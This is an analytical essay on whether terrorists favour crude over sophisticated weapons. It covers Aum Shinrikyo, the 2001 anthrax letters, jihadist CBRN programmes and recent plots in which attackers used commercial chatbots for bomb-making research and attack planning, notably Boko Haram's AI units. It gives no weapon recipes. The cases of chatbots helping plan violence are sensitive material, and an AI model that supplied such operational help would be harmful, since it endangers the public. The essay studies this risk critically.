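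Olson's argument holds for chemical weapons but not for biological ones. Aum made a nerve agent and killed people with it, but nothing suggests that it had a working biological weapon, so its case doesn't show that an incompetent group can make one. In its biological programme, Aum repeatedly attacked a huge city without harming anyone, as far as investigators could tell, which makes "close" a poor description of the programme.

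Before 1995, many specialists assumed that terrorists might want weapons of mass destruction as a bargaining tool but wouldn't use them. *Globally Aum* (Reader, 2012) provides clear evidence against that assumption, since Aum tried to use almost every such weapon it managed to produce. One clear case is enough to show that a group can want to kill without limit, but estimating how often such a group would succeed takes many more cases.

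A third explanation is that Aum failed because it was badly organised, and that better information would not have helped. Unseen Japan, a website about Japanese society, quotes Hiroyuki Kano, a former member, as calling the whole organisation "so haphazard". Kano recalled that people who made mistakes kept their positions and that nobody felt individually responsible. But he had also been sure that such a disorganised group could never have hidden the Sakamoto murders for years, and it had. Aum could be careful when a task was simple enough for a dozen committed people to handle.

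The organisational explanation is persuasive for the biological programme, where the group disregarded evidence it already had. It gives less reason to expect other groups to fail in the same way. Asahara's style of leadership may be common among apocalyptic groups, because the devotion that makes followers willing to kill also makes them reluctant to deliver bad news. But nobody has shown that these traits always go together, and a group with the same aims and more honest deputies would not have had this weakness.

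### How officials, and then AI researchers, used the case

The first attempt to generalise from Aum went badly. Four months after the subway attack, the State Department's counterterrorism coordinator said that a barrier had fallen and that similar attacks were now likely. Between 1998 and 2001 the United States spent billions of dollars preparing for chemical and biological terrorism. Even Hoffman, who had described terrorists as conservative in their choice of weapons, wrote in 1998 that Aum might have changed that forever.

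Reader recounts that the political scientist David Rapoport called the idea that Aum had crossed a threshold wildly inaccurate, and argued that security agencies should keep planning mainly for conventional weapons. In 2001, al-Qaeda killed almost 3,000 people with hijacked airliners, and some former officials believe that the focus on Aum had left the United States unprepared. Reader thinks it would be an overstatement to say that Aum directly influenced the success of those attacks, but agrees that it had shaped what the agencies expected. More groups did try chemical weapons, as officials had predicted, with later surges in Iraq and Syria. But those weapons did not come to dominate terrorism, and no group since has matched the number of people injured in Tokyo.

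*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) opens its discussion of bioterrorism with Aum's subway attack. It says that the cult made and used a chemical weapon "with limited expertise", and that similar groups with AI could do far worse. In its account, AI could guide people through every stage of a biological attack and so replace specialised knowledge and resources.

Whether Aum had "limited expertise" affects what its failures imply about AI misuse. If the group knew little, AI could supply what it lacked, and the danger from the next such group looks much greater. If it knew a great deal, its failures suggest obstacles that knowledge doesn't remove. A contributor to the Rasmussen and Hafez workshop went to the other extreme and called Aum "by far the most technologically innovative terrorist organization in history". Aum had doctors, scientists, buildings and millions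 of dollars but lacked the particular skill that its biological work required, so "limited expertise" is misleading as a description of the whole group.

Hendrycks and colleagues also move from a chemical attack to engineered pathogens without mentioning that Aum tried biological weapons first and hurt nobody. Including those attempts would have made the example less frightening, but it would also have supported part of their case. A very good adviser might help a group that fails because it lacks specialised skill, particularly if the advice covers most of the obstacles instead of one. Aum's history doesn't show whether AI can teach that kind of skill.

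Aum's history casts doubt on the assumption that such a group would listen to an AI system's advice. Its leaders had clear evidence that their first biological product didn't work, and they used it anyway. An AI system might have been harder to ignore than a junior follower, since it would have had no reason to flatter Asahara. But his deputies might have kept its answers from him, as they did with other bad news.

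The number of groups that would count as "similar" is also uncertain. Danzig, quoted by Global Security Newswire, compared the danger from cults to Russian roulette, saying that most of them follow bizarre ideas that come to nothing, "and then one of those chambers turns out to be loaded". The comparison captures how hard it is to know which group to fear, and White House officials had not heard of Aum before the subway attack. It is less useful for estimating the odds, because nobody knows how many chambers there are. Aum's combination of apocalyptic belief, wealth, scientists and years of lax policing has been extremely rare. If AI only makes groups like that more capable, the number of possible attackers stays very small. Hendrycks and colleagues raise a larger worry, that AI could make the wealth and the scientists unnecessary. Aum had both, so it is poor evidence about what people without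 them could do.

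## The anthrax letters and the plots that failed: how access decides the outcome

In September and October 2001, someone mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists. The letters killed five people, while Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. The FBI came to believe that one man had prepared the letters using what he had access to at work.

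According to the US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), another 17 people fell ill. Investigators recovered four envelopes, and none of their intended recipients died. The dead included two postal workers, a hospital employee and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut. About 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution. The spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms, and a sorting centre in New Jersey didn't reopen until 2005.

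### The case against Bruce Ivins

Investigators looked into more than 1,000 people, starting with those who had the scientific ability, access to the right strain of anthrax, and a link to Princeton, New Jersey, where the sender had posted the letters. For a time they suspected Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland and could have used the strain there. The FBI later cleared him. In 2007, genetic tests led investigators to a single flask at the laboratory, and Hatfill had never had access to the rooms that held it.

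Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher, had made and maintained the flask's contents. He had spent unexplained nights alone in the laboratory just before each set of letters was mailed. The FBI ruled out everyone else with access to the flask and concluded that Ivins had acted alone. He died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that Ivins had denied involvement and that his family and some friends still insisted he was innocent.

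The scientific evidence was weaker than the FBI had suggested. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found that science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (National Academies, 2011) explains that the spores in the letters shared genetic features with those in the flask, but that the FBI had not fully explored other explanations for the similarity. Alice Gast, who chaired the committee, told the Associated Press (2011) that the evidence was "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated". The committee did not see classified material and took no position on whether Ivins was guilty.

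The evidence that the sender relied on a laboratory is stronger than the case against Ivins. The committee agreed that the FBI had identified the strain correctly. Scientists isolated that strain in Texas in 1981, and nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of it, so the spores almost certainly descended from a laboratory's stock. The laboratory may not have been Ivins's, or even American. The committee wanted further review of samples from an overseas site, some of which had given inconsistent signs of the same strain. The sender could also have stolen the anthrax or received it from someone else, but is very unlikely to have produced it without any material from a laboratory.

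### How anthrax can be the easy choice

Access means already having, for some other reason, the materials, equipment, skill and privacy that a method needs. Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years. If he sent the letters, he had acquired nearly everything he needed at public expense, and the extra work was a few weeks of late nights and a long drive to a postbox. The attack was sophisticated, because it depended on specialist skill and controlled material, but it may have been the simplest method available to him.

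Access can reverse the attacker's choice in the invented example used earlier, where the crude method A was worth 6 to the attacker and the sophisticated method B only 1. Suppose the attacker has a job that already involves B's materials, which raises B's chance of success from 2 to 20 percent and cuts its cost from 5 to 2. B is then worth 0.2 × 300 − 2 = 58. An insider also has to worry about being an obvious suspect, but even if that worry lowers B's value by 40, B is still worth 18, three times as much as A.

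Step 2 can therefore predict a sophisticated attack when the attacker is an insider. Records of past attacks wouldn't show this, because very few people have an insider's access and almost none of them want to kill anyone.

The sender's aim may have influenced the choice of anthrax as much as ease did. The US Department of Justice argues that Ivins feared the vaccine programme he had devoted his career to was about to end, and points out that it revived after the attacks. The department inferred this motive from emails and conversations, since Ivins never confessed. If the department is right, a shooting would have been useless to him, because he needed people to worry about anthrax. The first letters also told their readers to take penicillin, which suggests that the sender was not trying to kill as many people as possible.

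Ivins's last months provide a weak comparison. In July 2008, according to the department, he told a therapy group that he planned to kill co-workers and others who had wronged him, and agents then found body armour and hundreds of rounds of ammunition at his home. If he meant it, he had turned to ordinary weapons once his aim was personal revenge. But the FBI was watching him closely by then, so he may have had little choice.

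Access to a dangerous agent isn't the same as having a weapon of mass destruction. Ackerman and Jacome distinguish the agent, the substance that does the harm, from the weapon, which combines an agent with a means of delivery. They describe Ivins's agent as sophisticated and his means of delivery as unsophisticated. A laboratory job may give someone access to a sophisticated agent without providing a sophisticated way to deliver it.

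The Rajneeshees, a religious commune in Oregon, are a second example of attackers who had access. In 1984 members deliberately spread salmonella in food. Nobody died, but *Breaking taboos* gives a total of 751 people made ill. The commune ran its own medical clinic with a laboratory, so it had trained staff and an ordinary reason to handle bacteria. Members apparently wanted to keep local people from voting in a county election, and making them ill for a few days served that aim better than shooting them would have.

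The Rajneeshees infected more than 30 times as many people as the anthrax letters did, using a far less dangerous organism that many more people could have obtained. A threat model that considers only the most closely guarded laboratories would therefore leave out attackers with more modest access. But two successful cases can't show how often insiders succeed, because insiders who fail or decide against attacking may leave no record.

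### Al-Qaeda's search for scientists

Al-Qaeda had money, bases and willing recruits, but it never managed to place someone in a position like Ivins's. Dass's *Jihadists' Use and Pursuit of Weapons of Mass Destruction* compares its efforts with those of the Islamic State. Al-Qaeda began trying to buy nuclear material in 1993 or 1994. One reported deal for uranium was worth $1.5 million, but its outcome is unknown. There is no evidence that the group ever obtained a nuclear weapon or material suitable for one.

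Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme started in 1999 with Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a microbiologist at a Pakistani government research council. Ahmed attended conferences and visited laboratories abroad, but failed to obtain a dangerous strain. Al-Qaeda then turned to Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian army medical officer with a degree in biochemistry. Sufaat was still working in Kandahar when the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in October 2001 forced him to leave. He tried to restart the work in Indonesia with help from a senior militant's relative who worked at a microbiology institute. The relative refused to cooperate, and the authorities arrested Sufaat soon afterwards.

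Both scientists had relevant training, but neither had access to a dangerous strain. The relative at the institute may have been the closest al-Qaeda came to recruiting an insider in Indonesia, and one person's refusal blocked that route.

Scientific education is fairly common among terrorists, so it is a poor measure of how many could build such weapons. In CTC Sentinel, Bergen describes a 2006 study of 79 jihadists responsible for five major attacks. More than half had attended university, and more than half of those had scientific or technical degrees, yet the attackers used bombs and hijacked aircraft. The study shows that a group can have plenty of engineers and still rely on conventional methods. It doesn't show that technically educated terrorists always prefer those methods, because the researchers chose the attacks first and then looked up the attackers' education.

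Al-Qaeda became interested in biological weapons partly because of American warnings about them. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then the group's deputy leader, wrote in an email that it had noticed these weapons only after Americans repeatedly expressed concern that they were easy and cheap to make. The warnings had evidently made him think success was more likely.

Even so, al-Qaeda invested little in the simpler part of its programme. Its project on crude poisons had a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and its best-known camp for this work trained four or five people at a time. This looks more like a side project than an all-out effort to obtain the weapon the group most wanted.

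Al-Qaeda's leaders also rejected some plans. Jose Padilla, an American recruit, proposed setting off a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material using ordinary explosives. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who organised the September 11 attacks, turned the idea down as "a little too complicated". In 2003, a cell asked Zawahiri to approve a chemical attack in New York. He consulted other leaders and called it off at the last minute, saying they had "something better in mind".

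Dass blames al-Qaeda's failure to carry out large attacks with these weapons mainly on a lack of technical skill and difficulty getting materials. This explains the nuclear and anthrax programmes well, but it is less convincing for the New York plot, because the group's own leaders called it off. Some leaders opposed using such weapons, and bin Laden worried about how ordinary Muslims would react.

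In Dass's model, a group needs all of four things to carry out an attack: willing leaders, materials, technical capability and a suitable opportunity. The absence of an attack therefore doesn't show which of these was missing, or whether several were. The Maryland database lists 48 CBRN incidents involving al-Qaeda between 1990 and 2017, none of which ended in a successful use of an agent. Most never reached a stage that tested the plotters' technical ability, so they shouldn't all be counted as technical failures.

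### Chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria

Al-Qaeda in Iraq used chlorine in bombs in 2006 and 2007, though the blasts caused the deaths. This was hardly a switch to a sophisticated weapon, since the group was adding a common industrial chemical that it could steal to the vehicle bombs it already had. The chlorine may have spread fear, but it also gave American forces a reason to hunt down the people responsible. Dass reports that the chemical programme then went dormant until 2014. The disappointing results may not have been the reason, because the group was also losing leaders and local support at the time.

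The group's successor, the Islamic State, gained access by conquest. At its height, it ruled more people than live in New York City and had around 30,000 fighters. It took over university laboratories in Mosul and recruited specialists, some of whom had worked on Saddam Hussein's weapons. Suleiman al-Afari, an Iraqi civil servant who had not belonged to the group, agreed to supervise production because he feared losing his job.

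With these resources, the Islamic State produced mustard gas and fired it in shells and rockets, which Dass believes no terrorist group had done before. Bergen describes the gas as weak compared with that of the First World War. Dass counts 48 chemical attacks in Iraq and 28 in Syria. The total of 76 matches the private tally that Leitenberg warned might be inflated, so the two counts probably share a source. By either account, the attacks had little physical effect on the Islamic State's opponents. The group abandoned the programme in 2017, after it lost Mosul.

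After his capture, Afari said that the weapons were "more about creating horror" than about killing. He had good reason to play down what he had helped make, but the claim fits the attacks' small effect, and research on other groups gives it some support. *Breaking taboos* examined 140 insurgent groups between 1998 and 2012 and found that those that attacked cultural sites were more likely to pursue and use CBRN weapons. The researchers think both choices reflect a willingness to break accepted rules to shock people. That interpretation is plausible, but a correlation isn't direct evidence of what the groups were thinking.

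There are also signs that the Islamic State's leaders weren't fully committed to chemical weapons. The group boasted about its drones but published very little about its gas. Dass suggests the programme may have been a low priority that only a few people cared about.

### Small cells and lone actors

The British ricin case of 2003 shows how people can read too much into a foiled plot. In January that year, police searched a flat in Wood Green, north London, and found instructions and equipment for making poisons. Two years later, CBS News' *Man Guilty Of Murder In Ricin Raid* still reported that there had been traces of ricin, a plant toxin. There had been none, according to The Irish Times' *Scare stories about terrorist threat blown away*, an opinion piece by someone who had disputed the government scientists' evidence during the case.

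Kamel Bourgass, the main suspect, stabbed a detective to death while on the run, for which he received a life sentence. According to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission's *W v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2007), the jury at his second trial, over the poisons, convicted Bourgass of conspiring to cause a public nuisance but couldn't agree on whether he had conspired to murder. He received 17 years, and the jury acquitted the other defendants.

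It is unclear whether Bourgass wanted to kill many people or mainly to frighten them. Mohammed Meguerba, an alleged accomplice, described the plan to interrogators in Algeria. But the Special Immigration Appeals Commission's *Moloud Sihali v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2007) records that the British government chose not to rely on his statements, which were allegedly obtained through torture, and that an earlier judgment had found them unreliable.

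Later plotters had expert help from a distance. In 2017, two brothers in Sydney received instructions over Telegram from a third brother and an Islamic State specialist in Syria. The operation included plans to bomb a passenger flight and to release a poisonous gas. One of the brothers in Sydney sent photographs of his work to Syria, and the specialist told him to run a test. Of these cases, this is the closest to having a patient technical adviser on call, but the arrests came before anyone could learn whether the advice was enough.

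In 2018, German police arrested Sief Allah H., a Tunisian man in Cologne who had already made some ricin. Two people with links to the Islamic State had advised him over Telegram, one about the toxin and the other about explosives. In 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor with links to the group's Afghan branch. Bergen reports that the doctor was carrying material for making ricin.

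Bergen writes that terrorists' ricin weapons have almost always been duds, and gives the British, German and Indian cases as examples. But nobody used a ricin weapon in any of them, so they can't show how well one would have worked. Other evidence about the toxin may support Bergen's claim.

A job in medicine or science doesn't necessarily give someone useful access, either. Dass cites a 2016 anthrax plot in Kenya involving three medical interns and a medical student as an example of the danger from insiders. The four knew more biology than most people, and some of them worked in a hospital. But nothing in Dass's account suggests that they had any anthrax, whereas Ivins worked with it. Calling them all insiders hides this difference, which matters more than any other.

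One recent attacker, Axel Rudakubana, had no known link to a terrorist group. In July 2024 he attacked a children's dance workshop in Southport, in north-west England, killing three children and trying to kill ten other people. He used a kitchen knife he had bought online 16 days earlier, according to the judge's sentencing note, *R v Axel Rudakubana* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2025). Police searching his home found ricin, which the Crown Prosecution Service says he had made in his bedroom. The BBC reported that his sentence of at least 52 years in custody included a concurrent 12-year term for producing the ricin.

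### How the cases ended

| Ending | Case | Ordinary means? |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned or refused | Padilla's "dirty bomb" proposal | Al-Qaeda kept using them |
| Abandoned or refused | New York chemical plot, 2003 | No known replacement |
| Halted by war | Al-Qaeda's anthrax work in Afghanistan, 1999–2001 | Al-Qaeda used them throughout |
| Stopped by police | Bourgass, London, 2003 | A knife, while resisting arrest |
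| Stopped by police | Sydney, 2017 | A bomb plot in the same operation |
| Stopped by police | Cologne, 2018 | He was also getting advice on explosives |
| Stopped by police | Gujarat, 2025 | None known |
| Used with little effect | Al-Qaeda in Iraq, 2006–07 | Yes, in the same attacks |
| Used with little effect | Islamic State, 2014–17 | Yes, throughout |
| Made but not used | Southport, 2024 | Yes, a knife |

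Few of these attackers tried an exotic weapon, failed, and then turned to an ordinary one. Most of the groups pursued both at once and put far more effort into ordinary weapons. Bourgass's knife attack was an attempt to escape from the police, not another way of carrying out his plan.

Arrests reveal the least about step 2. They show that someone was interested in a weapon, but not whether that person could have made it work or would have gone through with using it. Counting arrests as failures also makes success look less likely than the evidence warrants. Suppose ten plots killed no one, and police stopped seven of them. If a researcher counts all ten as failed attempts, the method used earlier for empty records puts the chance of success at no more than 26 percent. But only three plots went ahead, and three failures are compatible with a chance as high as 63 percent. Even that limit could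 mislead, because the police may have caught the least careful plotters.

Arrests are some evidence of how hard a method is, because a long project gives the police more time to discover it, and the risk of being caught is part of the difficulty. To show that this risk steers attackers towards crude means, a researcher would need to know that the police stop a larger share of these plots than of ordinary ones. The police stop many ordinary plots too. In START's American data, attackers carried out fewer than half of the gun plots.

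Decisions to abandon a plan are much better evidence, because the people making them had a choice. Mohammed's objection to the "dirty bomb" is almost a statement of step 2, and he organised one of the most complicated terrorist attacks ever carried out. Zawahiri's remark about the New York plot is harder to interpret, because "something better" could have meant something simpler or something bigger. Both remarks are second-hand.

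If al-Qaeda in Iraq and the Islamic State wanted deaths, their chemical attacks that had little effect are a problem for step 2, because they could have killed more people by spending the same effort on ordinary bombs. If they wanted fear, the chemicals may have caused more of it with little extra effort. Access can also be temporary. The Islamic State had laboratories and specialists while it held Mosul, and lost them when it lost the city.

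The Southport attack is the most direct evidence on whether someone who wants to kill as many people as possible would still choose a knife. The BBC reported that the judge was satisfied Rudakubana had planned for some time to kill as many as he could, and found no evidence of a terrorist cause. Dass had suggested that a capable lone attacker might in future use a crude chemical or biological weapon instead of the usual knife or gun. Rudakubana had a biological toxin at home, but he left it there and used a knife.

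One case can't settle the matter, and nobody has established why he left the ricin behind. He may have doubted that it would work, or wanted to attack people face to face. Having a toxin is also very different from having a weapon that could kill many people, so the ricin and the knife were not equally easy ways to do that. His case does show that a person can work to make a biological agent, want to kill many people, and still attack with a kitchen knife. An estimate that treats everyone able to make such an agent as a future biological attacker will be too high.

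## How attackers take up new technology, including AI

The methods attackers use can change even if they always prefer simple ones, because a technology that is exotic in one decade can be ordinary in the next. Step 3 of the argument, that AI will not change which means are easiest, therefore needs evidence about how AI affects the effort each method takes, as well as evidence about attackers' habits.

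The earlier formula, chance of success × effect − cost, shows how an attacker can adopt a new technology without any change in tastes. In a hypothetical example, a method that uses the technology has a 50 percent chance of achieving an effect worth 20. While the technology is rare, finding it and learning to use it cost 12, so the method's value is 0.5 × 20 − 12 = −2, and the attacker sticks with a crude method worth 6. Once shops sell the technology and plenty of people can explain it, the cost falls to 3, the value rises to 7, and the attacker switches.

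### Dynamite and the Kalashnikov

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 as a tool for civil engineering. Hammes, drawing on Cronin's history, recounts that Russian revolutionaries used it to kill Tsar Alexander II in 1881, and that anarchists later carried out hundreds of bombings around the world. These attackers took an explosive that industry already bought in bulk and made it into small bombs that one person could carry.

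Cronin found that bombings clustered near explosives factories, which suggests that supply mattered. Attacks also spread as production did. Imitation mattered too. Hammes writes that successful bombings drew people to anarchism, which led to more bombings and better tactics.

The history of regulation also hints that supply matters. According to Hammes, controls reduced dynamite bombings in Europe in the late 19th and early 20th centuries, while bombings continued in the United States, which failed to regulate. But Europe and the United States differed in many other ways, and the American figures are patchy. Hammes gives a total of 216 bombings by anarchists and unionists between 1867 and 1934, or about three a year, yet also cites a newspaper report of one bombing a month in Chicago alone by 1908. The total must leave out many bombings, perhaps because they had no political motive.

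The Soviet Union designed the Kalashnikov rifle, or AK-47, for its own army rather than as a commercial product. It became common because Egypt, China and communist states in Europe built factories for it, and tens of thousands of the rifles reached legal and illegal markets. It was light, simple and extremely reliable, and it let small groups at least match government troops at close range.

Effective weapons don't always spread like this. In 1986, Afghan fighters shot down three Soviet helicopters with four shoulder-fired Stinger missiles, but terrorists have rarely used such missiles.

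### Drones and other borrowed technology

The Islamic State took up drones much as earlier attackers took up dynamite. In 2017 the group used cheap commercial drones and homemade ones against Iraqi forces. Hammes reports that it flew 70 missions in 24 hours and almost stopped the Iraqi military from moving.

Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, cite research finding that the group's innovation was in how it used and assembled existing technology. It used drones to drop explosives, to observe during other attacks, and to film propaganda, all without a state sponsor.

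Broekaert and Clarke divide attackers' adoption of new technology into four phases. First, early experiments go badly. Second, attackers refine their tactics while manufacturers improve the product. Third, there is a breakthrough. Fourth, security forces respond, and each side adapts to the other. The manufacturers' role matters for AI because the product improves without any effort by the attackers, so someone who finds a chatbot useless this year can try its successor next year.

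The four phases are less reliable as a forecast, though, because they fit technologies that attackers eventually learned to use well, and others may never get past the bad experiments. Attackers can also get worse at using a technology. The Islamic State became very good at building vehicle bombs, but the bombs' quality fell towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because many of the group's skilled engineers had died.

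Byman and Subrahmanian, in their CSIS brief of July 2026, describe terrorists as capable adopters of technology but not pioneers. Like Hoffman, they think failure would harm most groups too much for them to experiment freely, so it is safer to wait until companies or armies have shown that something works. One of their examples is Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistan-based militant group, which used a drone in 2023 to drop one of its members into Punjab. They expect terrorists to rely on commercial and freely available AI models in the same way, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

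Attackers can also use new technology in an old kind of attack. Before the New Year's Day ramming in New Orleans in 2025, the attacker scouted the area with smart glasses, then used a rented electric truck. Broekaert and Clarke suggest that he may have chosen an electric truck because it was quieter. A database would accurately record this as a vehicle attack but omit the new technology.

Attackers can adopt AI much faster than they adopted dynamite, because anyone with a phone and an internet connection can use a chatbot, wherever they live. Fourteen years passed between Nobel's patent and the tsar's death, whereas Islamic State supporters were experimenting with generative AI by about 2023, within roughly a year of ChatGPT's release. But fast adoption doesn't imply a large effect, because a chatbot gives attackers information rather than a more powerful material like dynamite, and they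 still have to find the materials and do the work.

### Newsreaders and religious duties

Broekaert and Clarke first saw Islamic State supporters use generative AI to make propaganda images. In August 2023, an unofficial pro-Islamic State outlet published advice on using ChatGPT securely. After the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, a supporter circulated a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter. Other supporters argued about whether their religion allowed this, and later videos blurred the presenter's face, apparently to respect a ban on imitating God's creation.

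In June 2025, the magazine of the group's Afghan branch went further and declared the use of AI a personal religious duty. It soon retracted the declaration, which some researchers attribute to ridicule from other jihadists. The magazine's advice on using AI was not very impressive. For example, it suggested using AI to think of religiously acceptable business ideas, such as a modest fashion business.

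Propaganda is the part of a group's work that outsiders can most easily see, and a group has good reason to keep its weapons work out of a magazine. This evidence therefore doesn't establish that jihadists were only dabbling.

### What AI helped attackers do

Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, listed three early cases in which AI supported offline violence. They appear below with two later ones.

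| Case | Reported use of AI | Means of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Planning | Vehicle bomb |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Preparing the attack and drafting a manifesto | Blade |
| New York, June 2025 | Help with making a bomb | Homemade bomb thrown onto subway tracks |
| Delhi, November 2025 | Research on bomb-making | Bomb |
| Montreal, August 2026 | Possible help with planning | Suspected school plot; method not public |

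In all four cases with a known weapon, it was a bomb or a blade. This supports step 1 but also points to a weakness in step 3. Building a bomb takes much more technical knowledge than using a kitchen knife, so AI could make bombs easier relative to knives and lead some attackers to switch, even if it never enabled anyone to build a CBRN weapon. There is room for such an effect, because attackers carried out only 26 percent of the bomb plots in START's American data. However, police stopped some of the others, and better technical advice wouldn't prevent an arrest.

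The Delhi case is the most serious of the five, and it illustrates how little a case can establish. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports that Tech Against Terrorism, which monitors extremists online, found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at the city's Red Fort. CSIS cites a charge sheet that India's National Investigation Agency filed in May 2026. According to the charge sheet, the main accused, who had links to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, used both YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket bomb.

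A charge sheet is the prosecution's account, and the two reports may well come from the same investigation. Even if the charge sheet is entirely accurate, it doesn't show how much the chatbot added, because the accused was also using YouTube. It also doesn't establish that what the accused learned about a rocket was used to make the bomb that exploded.

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research centre in The Hague, examined a wider set of cases in *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026. Its researchers, Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova, studied twelve violent plots in which the plotters used chatbots for support, and compared them with experts' predictions about misuse. They focused on Europe and North America and on operational uses rather than propaganda. They identified at least eleven such plots since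 the beginning of 2025, and they conclude that AI is quickly becoming a key feature of terrorist activity.

Plots chosen because they involved AI can show how plotters use it, but not how common that use is. Eleven cases across two continents in almost two years are few compared with the 45 terrorist attacks and plots that Europol recorded in the EU alone in 2025, although the definitions differ. The true number of AI cases is probably higher, since investigators don't always examine a suspect's chatbot history or publish what they find.

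Tech Against Terrorism's tracker of AI misuse covers mass violence as well as terrorism and violent extremism. Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation, reported in July that the tracker held more than 30 public cases in which AI had acted as an "operational assistant". The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The tracker's broader scope probably explains much of the difference from the ICCT count. It is also useful for AI developers, who have to worry about school shooters as much as members of al-Qaeda.

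The death toll counts deaths in cases where somebody used AI, whether or not AI caused them. A few very deadly attacks could account for most of the total. The group separately tests what chatbots will provide in response to dangerous requests, but those tests don't measure what attackers do with the responses.

### Are there more cases because more people use AI?

Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, report a sharp increase in plots and attacks involving AI. Plotters used commercial chatbots to learn and plan faster, visualise scenarios, and get step-by-step guidance, according to the summary of their findings in Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026).

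The increase is probably real, but it need not mean that AI has made attackers more dangerous. Wells had predicted in September 2025 that chatbots would turn up in more investigations because hundreds of millions of people were using them, many in place of search engines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of young men used chatbots for everyday questions in one year and 60 percent did three years later. The share of young plotters with a chatbot history would rise sixfold even if AI had never helped any of them. Police would also find more chatbot use once they began checking for it.

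To show that attackers are adopting AI as a tool for violence, a researcher would have to compare their use of it with that of similar people who aren't planning violence. If plotters used chatbots no more than their classmates did, AI would play roughly the same role in their plots as a search engine or a phone. It could still help them, as search engines presumably helped some attackers, but the number of cases involving chatbots would mostly reflect how popular chatbots are.

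### Boko Haram's AI units

The best evidence of organised use comes from Nigeria. In July 2026 the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published a study of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement with two rival factions, one aligned with the Islamic State. Antonia Juelich, who studies technology and terrorism, conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members.

According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the former members said both factions used AI before attacks to help identify captured military equipment, fix weapons and improve explosive devices. The factions also used it for tactical advice during operations and to help review what had gone wrong afterwards. The former members named six widely available tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek.

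Both factions had also organised training and support for using these tools. Foreign jihadists visited the camps to train selected commanders, and between 30 and 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. Specialist units managed the accounts and paid for subscriptions. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use AI themselves, so they sent questions to a commander or a member of a specialist unit, who sent back the answers.

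This arrangement suits a group in a poor region better than giving everyone a chatbot, because a few connected laptops can serve many fighters who have no internet access of their own. HSToday adds that the units make the capability more durable than any one member's knowledge. The Islamic State's vehicle bombs show why a group would want that durability, though a chatbot can't fully replace a dead engineer's hands-on skill.

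Attackers used AI for conventional attacks involving explosives, captured weapons and raids on military bases. In one case, trenches around the bases were holding up the Islamic State-aligned faction, and ADF Magazine reports that commanders asked AI for ways to jump over them. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes fighters trying to reproduce motorcycle jumps from a film. Eighteen fighters died in training, and eight made the jump.

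One former fighter, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), thought more highly of AI: "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." The motorcycle training suggests that the fighters still needed plenty of trial and error even with AI. The case does fit the older pattern of groups innovating to overcome an obstacle, as Hamas and the IRA had done.

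Some interviewees said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons in the past, and some expressed openness to them. Yet the group, which also had trainers and paid accounts, still used AI for bombs and raids. That could reflect a preference for familiar methods. It could equally mean that the tools available at the time weren't good enough to make anything else practical.

### How far to trust the interviews

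Few researchers could have done this study. MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) quotes Juelich as saying that it took almost a decade of work on the case and much trust-building. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, who were well placed to know about units that most fighters never saw.

They are also the people most likely to overrate those units. A specialist who ran the group's AI work has a reason to remember it as important, and people who trained together may repeat the same stories. Interviewing someone more than once can expose inconsistencies but doesn't add a witness, and the 57 interviews were with only 27 people, all of whom had left the group.

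The sources disagree about dates. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026, while Small Wars Journal dates most of them to 2023 and 2024. Juelich's own dates are more reliable. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved in 2024, but HSToday describes training sessions as late as 2025. Either some interviewees left after 2024 or they heard about the 2025 sessions from others.

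Most of what they described involved AI models that are now about two years old or older. Today's models are much more capable, so the same units could probably do more with them. Developers have also changed their safeguards since then, and the study did not test whether the group could still get round them.

The largest limitation is that Juelich didn't measure how much AI had improved the group's attacks, or claim that AI had made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Byman, who edited Juelich's Lawfare article, wrote in its introduction that Boko Haram had used AI to make itself more deadly. Former members believed this and may be right, but their belief isn't enough to estimate AI's effect.

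Their own examples show how hard it is to tell what AI contributed. One told Juelich that the group had once sent 200 fighters on an attack and lost 60 of them, and had then learned with AI's help that sending 20 sometimes made more sense. A commander might have learned that from the losses alone. Others credited AI with more powerful explosives. But jihadist networks had long passed weapons skills between groups, and foreign jihadists were visiting the camps over the same period, so visitors may have contributed as much as AI to any improvement.

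### Slow adoption or routine use?

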